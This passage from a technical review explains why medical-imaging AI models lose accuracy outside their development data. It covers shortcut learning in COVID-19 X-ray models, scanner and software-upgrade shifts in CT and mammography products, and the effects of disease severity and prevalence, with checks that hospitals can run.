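|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID and NIH | 26% | 40% | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 58% | 5% | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) says that accuracy fell by half. More exactly, the AUC of the networks in the first row fell from 0.99 to 0.76, which roughly halved their margin over guessing (an AUC of 0.5).

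A network trained on the Spanish dataset could learn to associate front-to-back X-rays with COVID-19, because recognising that view alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. In the other dataset, the view is less common in the COVID-19 source than among the controls, so a network that had learned this association would lose accuracy there.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was the complexity of the networks, but simpler ones, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, did not close the gap. The second was that the labels meant different things. X-rays in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC on the other dataset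 was 0.74 instead of 0.70. Each figure had a standard deviation of at least 0.05, so the difference means little.

Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained generative networks to turn a control image into a COVID-19 image and back. These networks made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

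Editing the images gave the most direct evidence. Swapping the side markers between one control image and one COVID-19 image raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the control from about one in a million to 50%. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. For the COVID-19 image, the probability fell only from above 99.99% to about 99%, so the model also relied on other features of that image, which may or may not have been medical. Because the test used only one pair of images, it shows that a marker can change a result drastically but not how often this happens.

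An external test will miss a shortcut that works equally well on the training data and the test data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals, and they conclude that only a minority of the models' accuracy came from genuine signs of COVID-19, but their data don't establish this. In both datasets, men were more common in the COVID-19 source than among the controls, but a program that predicted COVID-19 from sex alone would have an AUC of only about 0.54 on either. The view can't explain the remaining accuracy, because its association with COVID-19 ran in opposite directions in the two datasets. The position of the patient's shoulders, another cue that the datasets shared, might explain more of it.

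### The same task with matched patients

The clearest later evidence comes from *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023). They trained one network on COVIDx, the public dataset of the COVID-Net project, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit. Henry Ford's COVID-19 patients and controls came from the same hospitals and the same months, and all had a laboratory test within a week of the X-ray. The training sets were similar in size, at about 30,000 and 25,000 images. MIDRC, in the last column, is a public collection from many institutions.

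| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Of these two models, the one with the higher internal AUC barely beat guessing on outside images. The COVIDx network also did worse on outside images than DeGrave and colleagues' networks. One possible reason is that the Wisconsin and Valencia test sets each drew patients and controls from the same hospitals, so recognising an image's source helped little, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' external sets had the same two-source design as their training sets.

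Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the patients' and controls' images in each dataset differed in sharpness or contrast. They took normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. These networks had learned nothing about COVID-19, yet they separated COVIDx's patients from its controls with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC images, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, so neither property is a shortcut in those three collections, though there could be other shortcuts.

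Cropping or covering the markers would not have fixed the public datasets. *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) reports that networks trained on combined collections were just as accurate after the researchers blanked out everything outside the lungs, and that the bias remained. It attributes the bias to overall pixel values, which differ inside the lungs too.

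Castiglioni and colleagues' network did fairly well on a better-matched test. Its AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation and 0.81 on 110 later patients from the first hospital, all with suspected COVID-19 and bedside X-rays. It detected 59 of the 74 cases. Two radiologists reading the same images without clinical information each detected 47, with similar specificity. This was not an external test, but like the Henry Ford results, it suggests that a realistic AUC for COVID-19 on X-rays is nearer 0.8 than 1.

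### A careful project that still lost accuracy

The International Consortium for COVID-19 Imaging AI (ICOVAI), a group of hospitals and companies in Europe, set out to collect varied data and have several experts label it. Ten institutions supplied 1,092 CT scans of patients with suspected COVID-19, of whom 580 had a positive laboratory test and 512 had a negative one. The consortium added 194 scans from a lung cancer screening trial as further controls, for a total of 1,286. Two or three radiologists scored each scan on CO-RADS, a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (typical of COVID-19).

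Topff, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2023), in *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19*, tested the model on 374 patients from five other hospitals. The model outlined the lungs as well as before, but its outlines of diseased areas matched the experts' less closely, and the Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.59. (The Dice score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two outlined volumes, so 1 is a perfect match.) The model's agreement with radiologists on CO-RADS, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

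The labels may explain part of this. The consortium had dropped 409 scans because every reader gave a different score, which removed almost a third of the collection and probably the hardest part of it. For the external test, a third radiologist settled disagreements and the scans stayed in. Of the 48 external scans that radiologists put in category 3, the middle of the scale, the model put two in that category, 22 in category 5 and 12 in category 1. A change of annotators may also explain part of the fall in the Dice score. Topff and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the edges of faint disease in different places because they used different display settings.

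The internal results contained a warning sign. The model's kappa was 0.78, higher than the kappa of 0.72 between the radiologists, which was calculated with the disputed scans included.

### Published reviews and clinical use

Most developers did not check for such a drop before publishing. Topff and colleagues cite a 2021 review in Nature Machine Intelligence by Roberts and colleagues, in which only 8 of 37 deep learning papers on COVID-19 imaging had an external test, even though all 37 had passed the review's quality check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason. Zhang and colleagues say that very few models did well in real clinical tests, citing Roberts and colleagues and a BMJ review of COVID-19 prediction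 models by Wynants and colleagues.

Commercial products had problems too. In an independent test by Jungmann and colleagues, described by Topff and colleagues, four products for detecting COVID-19 on CT had specificities ranging from 31% to 80%. Only one had acceptable sensitivity, and at most a quarter of each product's positive results were correct.

Some models did stay accurate on external data. Topff and colleagues report that a CT model trained by Lessmann and colleagues at a single centre had a kappa of 0.60 on its internal test and 0.69 on an external one. They also list multicentre studies with external tests and AUCs from 0.87 to 0.98, though those models had a simpler task, sorting scans into two or three classes.

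The faulty X-ray models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. Several hospitals installed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, still cites AUCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging models.

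### Was haste to blame?

One defence of the field is that scarce data and a rush to help caused the failures, not neural networks themselves. Zhang and colleagues' comparison supports this, because a model trained on a similar amount of better-matched data kept its accuracy at three outside sites. Janizek also told Physics World that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while better data had a sizeable one.

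Haste explains only part of this failure. DeGrave and colleagues point out that researchers had already combined sources in the same way for other diseases, including in a 2017 tuberculosis study. ICOVAI took more care than most, and its model still lost accuracy. Even researchers in a hurry could have found many of the faults with little effort.

### Checks that would have caught the faults

The easiest check is to count patients and controls by source, which requires no model. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, COVID-19 patients account for 312 of the 408 X-rays from one source and none of the 112,120 from the other. A similar count by X-ray view would have shown the imbalance in the Spanish dataset and at the second Lombardy hospital.

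In Zech and colleagues' study, scoring the model within each hospital exposed the pneumonia shortcut. That test is impossible when a source has only patients or only controls, and this problem should stop a project before training starts. Software can't reliably correct such a dataset, because when source and disease coincide, methods that make a network ignore the source also make it ignore the disease. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World.

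Heatmaps could have revealed that the models used markers, but only if developers had looked at enough of them. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that groups with COVID-19 models each published one to three heatmaps. Swapping markers between a few dozen pairs of images would have been more informative, though neither method would reliably reveal a difference in contrast across the whole image. Developers needed an external test on patients and controls from the same hospitals to detect that.

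The label faults need different checks. Developers could have included controls with other kinds of pneumonia and reported the false alarm rate for them separately. ICOVAI could have kept its 409 disputed scans in a separate test set, which would have shown how the model handled uncertain cases before it reached another hospital.

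## Checking scanners, protocols and image processing

Acquisition shift is the change in how images look from one machine or setting to another. It is easier to test than most other differences between hospitals because software can often reconstruct the same patient's image in several ways.

### From the detector to the model

The table follows an image through the steps at which its pixels can change.

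| Step | What differs | Effect on the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and vendor | Pixel size, sensitivity, built-in filters | Different sharpness and background texture |
| Dose | Number of X-ray photons | A quarter of the photons doubles the noise relative to the signal |
| View and position | Beam direction, standing or lying | Organs change size and shape; the heart looks larger in a front-to-back X-ray |
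| CT slice thickness | Depth of tissue averaged in each slice | Thick slices dilute small nodules; thin slices are noisier |
| CT reconstruction kernel | Filter that turns raw data into slices | Sharp kernels strengthen edges and noise; soft kernels smooth both |
| MRI field strength and sequence | Magnet strength, timing of radio pulses | Different noise; fluid can be bright or dark |
| Vendor post-processing | Edge enhancement, contrast, noise reduction | Different edges, texture and brightness |
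| File conversion | Number of grey levels | Going from 12 bits to 8 merges every 16 neighbouring levels |
| Brightness window | Range of values between black and white | Everything outside the range turns pure black or white |
| Resizing and compression | Pixels averaged, detail discarded | Less fine detail; compression can add block patterns |

Machines of the same model can produce images that look different. Cambridge University Hospitals had two X-ray machines of the same GE model with different post-processing settings, according to *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*. Images also differ between vendors. In the example mammograms in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Hologic's images emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's the least.

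Sharpening changes the pixel values a model receives, and can make a small bright spot look denser than a large one of the same tissue. For example, a simple sharpening filter adds to each pixel's value the difference between that value and the average of its two neighbours. In a row with values 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, the bright pixel becomes 20 + (20 − 10), or 30, and the pixels beside it fall to 5. In the middle of a wide bright area, where the neighbours are also 20, the value stays at 20.

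Radiologists can adjust an image's brightness and still recognise the same shadow. A network multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds up the results, so a change to the whole image can slightly alter thousands of these sums. If most of these changes shift the score in the same direction, the total effect can be large. When all the training images are similarly sharp, nothing in training makes the network ignore differences in sharpness either.

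Radiologists are also sensitive to acquisition changes, but to different ones than models are. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with models from a public competition, using 28,278 mammograms. For each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure, the combined model's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. Stronger breast compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no clear effect on the model. Machines usually give thicker and denser breasts more exposure, so differences between patients may explain some of the model's drop in specificity, although the study adjusted for several clinical factors.

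### The same patients, processed differently

The cleanest evidence comes from studies that test a model on different images of the same patients. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025), Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues ran a commercial product on 300 lung screening CT scans from Tianjin, each in four versions. They tested whether it found the nodule that decides a patient's follow-up, which they defined as the one with the largest solid, noncalcified part. Two radiologists had found such a nodule in 111 of the scans.

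| Kernel and slice thickness | Sensitivity per scan | Nodule detected | Nodule type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft, 1 mm | 77.5% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sharp, 1 mm | 31.5% | 82.0% | 17.7% |
| Medium-soft, 2 mm | 74.8% | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Soft, 2 mm | 74.8% | 84.7% | 60.4% |

The last column covers only the scans in which the product also ranked that nodule as the largest.

With the sharp kernel, the product still detected most of the nodules but usually got their type wrong. It missed 76 of the 111 positive scans, but in 58 of those 76 it had found the nodule and labelled it calcified. Calcified nodules are usually harmless, so the product treated these scans as having no nodule that needed follow-up. The likely reason is that a sharp kernel makes small solid nodules brighter, as in the sharpening example, and calcium is also bright on CT. With the soft kernel, the product made the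 opposite error and labelled 16 of 53 solid nodules as hazy, nonsolid ones.

The radiologists had judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which may slightly favour that kernel but can hardly explain a fall from 87.7% to 17.7%. A buyer who read only that the product detects over 80% of important nodules with either kernel would miss this problem.

Slice thickness made no significant difference between 1 mm and 2 mm, but it mattered over a wider range in a test of another product. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the scans of 63 patients at three thicknesses. The product found 150 of 188 nodules on 5 mm slices, with 177 false marks. It found 172 on 1 mm slices, with 330 false marks, and 163 on 0.25 mm slices, with 295 false marks.

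Going from 5 mm to 1 mm slices therefore found 22 more nodules but added 153 false marks, about seven for each extra nodule. Higashibori and colleagues consider 1 mm the best setting because the product is meant to reduce missed nodules, but the vendor recommends 5 mm. The radiologists compiled their list of nodules mainly from 1 mm slices, so the comparison may slightly favour that thickness. The thinnest slices were noisier, and the product's training data contained none like them.

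File conversion had a smaller effect in *WindowNet*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays. Reducing the number of grey levels lowered the mean AUC from 0.772 to 0.759. No single brightness window was best for every finding, so a hospital that exports X-rays with one fixed window may improve the model's accuracy on some findings and reduce it on others.

### How a small shift doubles the alarms

Suppose the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the scores of ill patients follow a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 0.43, the model flags 9.7% of healthy patients and 96% of ill patients.

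A scanner upgrade then adds 0.045 to every score. The model now flags 198 of every 1,000 healthy patients, about twice as many as before, because many healthy patients had scores just below the threshold. It also flags 98 of every 100 ill patients. The AUC stays at 0.98, and raising the threshold to 0.475 restores the original results.

The same shift increases false alarms by a larger proportion when they are rare. At a threshold of 0.50, the share of healthy patients flagged would rise from 2.3% to 6.1%. Screening products often have to operate at false-alarm rates this low.

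### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and their colleagues saw this happen with Mia, a commercial breast screening product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. They ran it on 55,916 routine examinations from 2016 to 2019, all taken on five Hologic machines of the same model. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on this Hologic model.

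Mia's AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a new threshold, but the recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at a different time on each.

The explanation was in the image headers, which showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself hadn't changed, but its monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one. The first human reader showed no similar jump, with monthly rates of 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

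Different women attended before and after the upgrades, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the staggered dates make it strong evidence. A change in patients would explain the result only if it happened at each machine just when the software changed. The upgrade included several image enhancements, and the researchers could not say which one mattered. Sharpening is a plausible candidate, since it was enough on its own in Roschewitz and colleagues' simulated upgrade.

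Kheiron eventually set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and detected 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader recalled 5.4% and detected 261. Separate thresholds made Mia usable again, though it still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader.

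### When the patients change too

In most comparisons between machines, each machine has imaged different people. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women from five English screening services. Its accuracy was similar on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But its recall rate was 10.9% for women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Scotland, and 6.3% for those imaged on Hologic's older Lorad Selenia.

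The agreement with the Scottish result is striking, but the two Hologic scanner models were used on different women, so the 4.6-point gap isn't purely an equipment effect. The same caution applies to the second part of the study, in which the AI model ran silently at 12 sites in London. With thresholds based on older images, mostly from 2016, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, and the AI model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

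The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the model's ranking of cases had not worsened. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues list newer machines as one cause of the excess recalls, along with changes in readers' behaviour and the mix of cases. The new thresholds didn't fully solve the problem. The team wanted the model to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, but at the second service it still recalled over five points more.

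*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* reports that breast density models trained on one manufacturer's images did significantly better on that manufacturer's images than on others'. A model trained on images from three manufacturers generalised best, but was weakest on GE images, of which there were few. In this study too, the women imaged differed between manufacturers.

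The review *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, which covers 100 studies from 2020 to 2025, attributes AUC losses of 10% to 20% on external scanners to differences in reconstruction kernel. External scanners are usually in other hospitals and image different patients, so the losses can't be attributed to the kernel without a test like Mao and colleagues'. It is also hard to tell why a remedy works. In *Noise Injection* (Mai and Hall, 2025), adding artificial noise to training X-rays raised the AUC at other hospitals from 0.827 to 0.879, but those hospitals differed in many ways besides noise.

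Study design can partly separate the effect of the scanner manufacturer from the effect of the hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* used chest X-rays from Fuji machines at two hospitals and GE machines at one of them. Comparing Fuji images across the hospitals keeps the manufacturer the same, and comparing Fuji with GE images within one hospital keeps the hospital the same. The comparison within one hospital can still mix differences between machines with differences between patients, because a hospital may send its sicker patients to one machine.

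### Failures linked to image texture

File headers don't record everything that affects an image. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for problem images using only the pixels. They applied a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, with long waves for gradual changes in brightness and short ones for fine detail. They then averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency to get one curve per X-ray, and used software to group X-rays with similarly shaped curves.

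A network trained on CheXpert images was tested on three other collections. Its AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and share of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. For pleural effusion in the NIH images, the AUC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 in the worst group. Splitting the same images by age, sex or X-ray view gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so those routine checks would have missed the weak group.

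The figure of 0.645 needs some care because Halimi and colleagues chose the worst group after seeing the results, and that group pools outliers from clusters of fewer than ten images each. In two of their nine comparisons, the outliers scored higher than average. They had also shrunk every X-ray to 264 by 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail where sharpening and noise would show. The method is useful for picking out images that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't identify the cause, since an unusual curve could reflect a patient's build or disease as well as the machine.

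### Five checks, in order

Medical images normally come as DICOM files, whose headers have fields for the manufacturer, model, software version, slice thickness and kernel. A hospital should count its recent examinations by each of these and ask the vendor which combinations it has tested. Headers can be incomplete, and converting images to an ordinary picture format usually discards them. Two machines of the same model can also have different post-processing, so the hospital should list each machine separately and ask the engineers for its settings.

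**One check is to run the model on matched cases from each machine.** The patients should be similar in age and reason for examination and, in screening, in whether it is their first visit. In the study by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, first readers recalled 11.8% of women at a first screen and 5.5% of women overall, so a machine used for many first screens can have a higher recall rate even if its images are no different. If the model's recall rate differs between machines but the human readers' rate on the same cases doesn't, the images are the more likely cause.

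**Comparing score distributions** between machines requires no diagnoses, so a hospital can do it within weeks. The most useful figure is the share of scores above the threshold on each machine. With 400 examinations per machine and a true share of 10%, the observed share will usually fall between 7% and 13%, so a doubling would stand out. Similar distributions are weaker evidence that there is no problem, since Roschewitz and colleagues missed most scanner shifts when they compared outputs.

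**A hospital can reprocess the same image in several ways and compare the scores.** Any change in the score must then come from the processing. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* offers a good template. It rebuilt 100 chest CT scans at three simulated dose levels and with three kernels, giving nine versions of each scan. For X-rays, staff may be able to change the settings on the machine, as the Cambridge team did. The test should include plenty of patients who score near the threshold, and the hospital should count how many cross it, because a small average change in score can hide many changed results. MRI is harder to test because no software can fully reproduce a scan at another field strength, so a proper comparison means scanning volunteers twice.

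**Hospitals should retest the model after every upgrade** to the scanner, to the software that stores and sends the images, or to the model itself. Vendors regularly update their products (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). A hospital that upgrades one machine first can compare it with the others. Staff will quickly notice a jump in alarms, but a loss of sensitivity takes much longer to detect because cancers are rare. The Scottish data held only 66 screen-detected cancers among 10,256 examinations made after the upgrade, and Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases to set a stable threshold for the new version. A hospital that keeps the raw data from some confirmed cancers can reprocess them with the new software, if the machine allows it, and check sensitivity before the upgrade reaches every patient.

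## Comparing disease severity and prevalence with routine practice

A model can perform worse at a hospital than in a published study, even with the same scanners, because the hospital's patients have milder disease or fewer of them are ill. Milder disease lowers sensitivity and AUC. Lower prevalence alone changes neither, but it makes a larger share of the model's positive results false.

### Spectrum bias

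Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, found that many tests that first seemed promising later proved worthless, partly because researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of ill and healthy patients. Doctors now call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect" because accuracy naturally varies between groups of patients.

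Many diseases range from barely detectable to obvious, and a test makes most of its errors near the line between ill and healthy. A test set without such patients overstates accuracy. This easily happens when researchers recruit the two groups separately, for example by taking confirmed cases from hospital records and adding people with clean scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the resulting groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Four types of patient tend to be missing:

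| Missing patients | Example | Figure that comes out too high |
|---|---|---|
| Early or mild disease | Hairline fracture | Sensitivity |
| Look-alikes | Blood vessel that resembles a bone fragment | Specificity |
| Old disease | Healed fracture or scar | Specificity |
| Several conditions at once | Pneumonia with fluid around the lung | Both |

Treated disease, such as a pneumothorax with a drain already in place, can also make a test set too easy.

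Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.97 for obvious cases and 0.75 for subtle ones, both measured against the same healthy patients. Its overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the cases. If 20% of the cases are subtle, the overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.926. If 60% are subtle, the same model has an overall AUC of 0.838.

The makeup of the group without the disease affects the AUC in the same way. Suppose a model ranks ill patients above people with clean scans 95% of the time, but above people with look-alike conditions only 70% of the time. If 30% of the group without the disease have look-alike conditions and the rest have clean scans, the AUC is 0.875.

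### Enriched and consecutive test sets

An enriched test set has a larger share of ill patients than ordinary practice. Researchers enrich test sets because many serious findings are rare. In *Development and External Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, 519 consecutive emergency head CTs included only eight with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The model found all eight, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as about two thirds.

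Including a larger share of ill patients in a test set doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity if researchers draw the ill patients at random from all ill patients and the healthy ones at random from all healthy ones. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays, cites a review of 59 papers with a pooled sensitivity of 0.98 for pneumonia, and attributes such results to datasets with more disease than ordinary practice. That can explain the high sensitivity only if the cases are also easier. They may well be, since *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain more obvious disease than screening programmes encounter.

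*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which recruiting ill and healthy people separately tended to overstate performance threefold. The threefold figure presumably refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people. Tripling this ratio would raise both sensitivity and specificity from 0.80 to about 0.87.

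In *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, Hu, Patel and Ball (2024) measured the difference for seven prize-winning models that detect neck fractures. The competition asked each hospital for equal numbers of CT scans with and without fractures, and removed scans with motion artefacts, earlier surgery or incomplete coverage. Hu and colleagues ran the models on every adult neck CT for trauma from a Toronto emergency department in 2022. The table gives the seven models' average results on scans without contrast dye, the only type in the competition.

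| | Competition test set | Toronto, consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 789 | 1,308 |
| Scans with a fracture | 46% | 4.2% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 67% |
| Specificity | 94% | 93% |
| Predictive value | 93% | 35% |

Most of the fall in predictive value comes from the difference in prevalence. If each model had kept the sensitivity and specificity it had in the competition, the average predictive value would still have dropped to about 43% in Toronto.

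Prevalence alone can't explain the loss of sensitivity, and a likely cause is that the fractures were harder to detect. A neuroradiologist reviewed the missed fractures, including those on scans with contrast dye, and identified 88 factors that may have hidden them. Chronic or degenerative changes accounted for 53 and thin bone for 23. Unfamiliar equipment is a less likely explanation because the hospital had supplied other patients' scans to the competition. However, the Toronto scans included only 55 fractures, and one model lowered the average sensitivity by falling to 31%. The average without that model is 73%.

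The effect of severity is easier to see when researchers grade it within one group of patients. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported a test of four commercial chest X-ray products on 2,040 consecutive adult patients at four Danish hospitals. The products' overall sensitivity for airspace disease (lung shadows such as those of pneumonia) ranged from 72% to 91%, but it was 33% to 61% when the shadow was vague. Sensitivity for larger findings, including collapsed lungs and fluid, was 81% to 100%. Specificity for airspace disease was also lower on X-rays with several findings, falling from 85% to 96% with at most one finding to 27% to 69% with four or more.

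### Older patients and children

Age can also change the case mix. Harper and colleagues found a large fall in specificity for one neck fracture model. Suleman and colleagues link this fall to the older trauma patients in that test, and suggest that the patients' anatomy or scan quality may have differed. Older spines have more degenerative change, which Hu and colleagues also saw in false alarms. They cite a test by Voter and colleagues in which a commercial fracture product did worse in older patients. The product's overall sensitivity in that test was 55%, compared with 92% in its regulatory submission. But Suleman and colleagues give no separate results for older and younger patients, so age is only a plausible cause of the fall in specificity.

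A model can perform well overall on an age group it wasn't developed for. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a product developed for adults on 958 children. Its AUC was 0.94, and at the thresholds recommended for adults, its sensitivity was 87.5% and its specificity 82.3%. But it missed 14 of the 24 cases of atelectasis, so good overall results can hide low sensitivity for one finding.

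### Correcting for prevalence

The model in the opening example has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Its positive predictive value falls from 0.90 at 50% prevalence to 0.083 at 1%. Of 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, 100 are ill and the model flags 90 of them, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy patients.

The same correction applies to published results. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested a product that detects neck fractures on 155 patients with a fracture and 173 without. Its sensitivity was 90.3% and its specificity was 91.9%, so about 91% of its alarms were correct. At Toronto's prevalence of 4.2%, about 33% of its alarms would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

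Low prevalence also makes a negative result look more impressive than it is. In Toronto, the models were correct on 98.5% of the scans they cleared, but a program that cleared every scan would have been correct on 95.8%.

A hospital can also correct the probability for an individual patient. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the formula. Let r be the model's probability, π the prevalence for which it is calibrated, and π* the prevalence at the new hospital. Then:

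corrected probability = (π*/π) × r ÷ [(π*/π) × r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) × (1 − r)]

The calculation is simpler in odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. The patient's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the new prevalence odds and divided by the old prevalence odds.

For example, a model calibrated at 34.2% pneumonia prevalence might give a patient a score of 0.50 at a hospital where prevalence is 1.2%. These were the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The prevalence odds fall from 0.520 to 0.0121, which reduces the patient's odds from 1 to 0.0234, a corrected probability of about 0.023. An original score of about 0.83 would correspond to a 10% chance of pneumonia at the second hospital.

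The formula assumes that ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and that healthy patients do too. This is probably not true of Mount Sinai and the NIH, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and its labels counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. More generally, a hospital with less disease often has milder disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

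They illustrate the problem with an invented test for bacterial infection. The first study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. At a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value would be 78%. A second study, in the general population with the same 10% prevalence, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a positive predictive value of 50%. Correcting the first study's result for prevalence alone would therefore leave a doctor far too confident in a positive test.

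Kina and Petersen used a common prevalence to reduce a network's reliance on chest drains when detecting pneumothorax. They trained the network on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, while most of the other patients had none. The network in effect learned a high prevalence of pneumothorax for patients with drains and a low one for the rest. Its AUC was 0.23 on test cases that broke this pattern. After they recalibrated the two groups separately to the same prevalence, the AUC was 0.73 both on these cases and on those that fitted the pattern. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test set had only 100 images.

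### Finding weak subgroups without detailed records

Many datasets don't record disease severity, so results can't be split by it. The most direct solution is to ask a radiologist to grade the diseased test cases. If there are too many images to grade, software can search for groups of images on which the model does badly.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted a method called DOMINO to compare a diagnostic model's accuracy between groups of similar images. A separate network, CLIP, converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. The software shortens this list, adds the diagnostic model's prediction, and sorts the images into 15 groups with similar appearance and predictions. It can sort the images without their diagnoses, which are needed only to measure accuracy.

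They first tested the method by adding two artificial marks to X-rays and recording only one of them. The software found groups of images that showed the effect of the unrecorded mark. On real CheXpert images, a network that detected enlarged hearts was about 90% accurate in most groups but less than 60% accurate in some. Splitting the images by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, produced no group with accuracy that low. In a collection of skin lesion images, accuracy in one group was only 5%.

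Such low figures can be misleading. The skin group had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have flagged nearly all the benign ones as malignant. The software groups images partly by the model's predictions, so it may just have collected lesions that the model flags, and most flags are wrong when cancer is this rare. A doctor should look at the images in a weak group and identify what they have in common before anyone treats them as a distinct type of patient.

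In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method whose groups are easier to interpret. They train programs to estimate missing details, such as age bracket, image quality or X-ray view, from the image. They then calibrate the estimates on a small set of images that have records. An auditor can use the estimates to compare, for example, sharp and blurred retinal photographs. Errors in the estimates will usually make the groups look more alike than they are.

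Using these groups in training raised accuracy in the worst-performing group on CheXpert by 2 to 13 percentage points with four methods and lowered it by 3 points with a fifth.

### Matching a test set to local referrals

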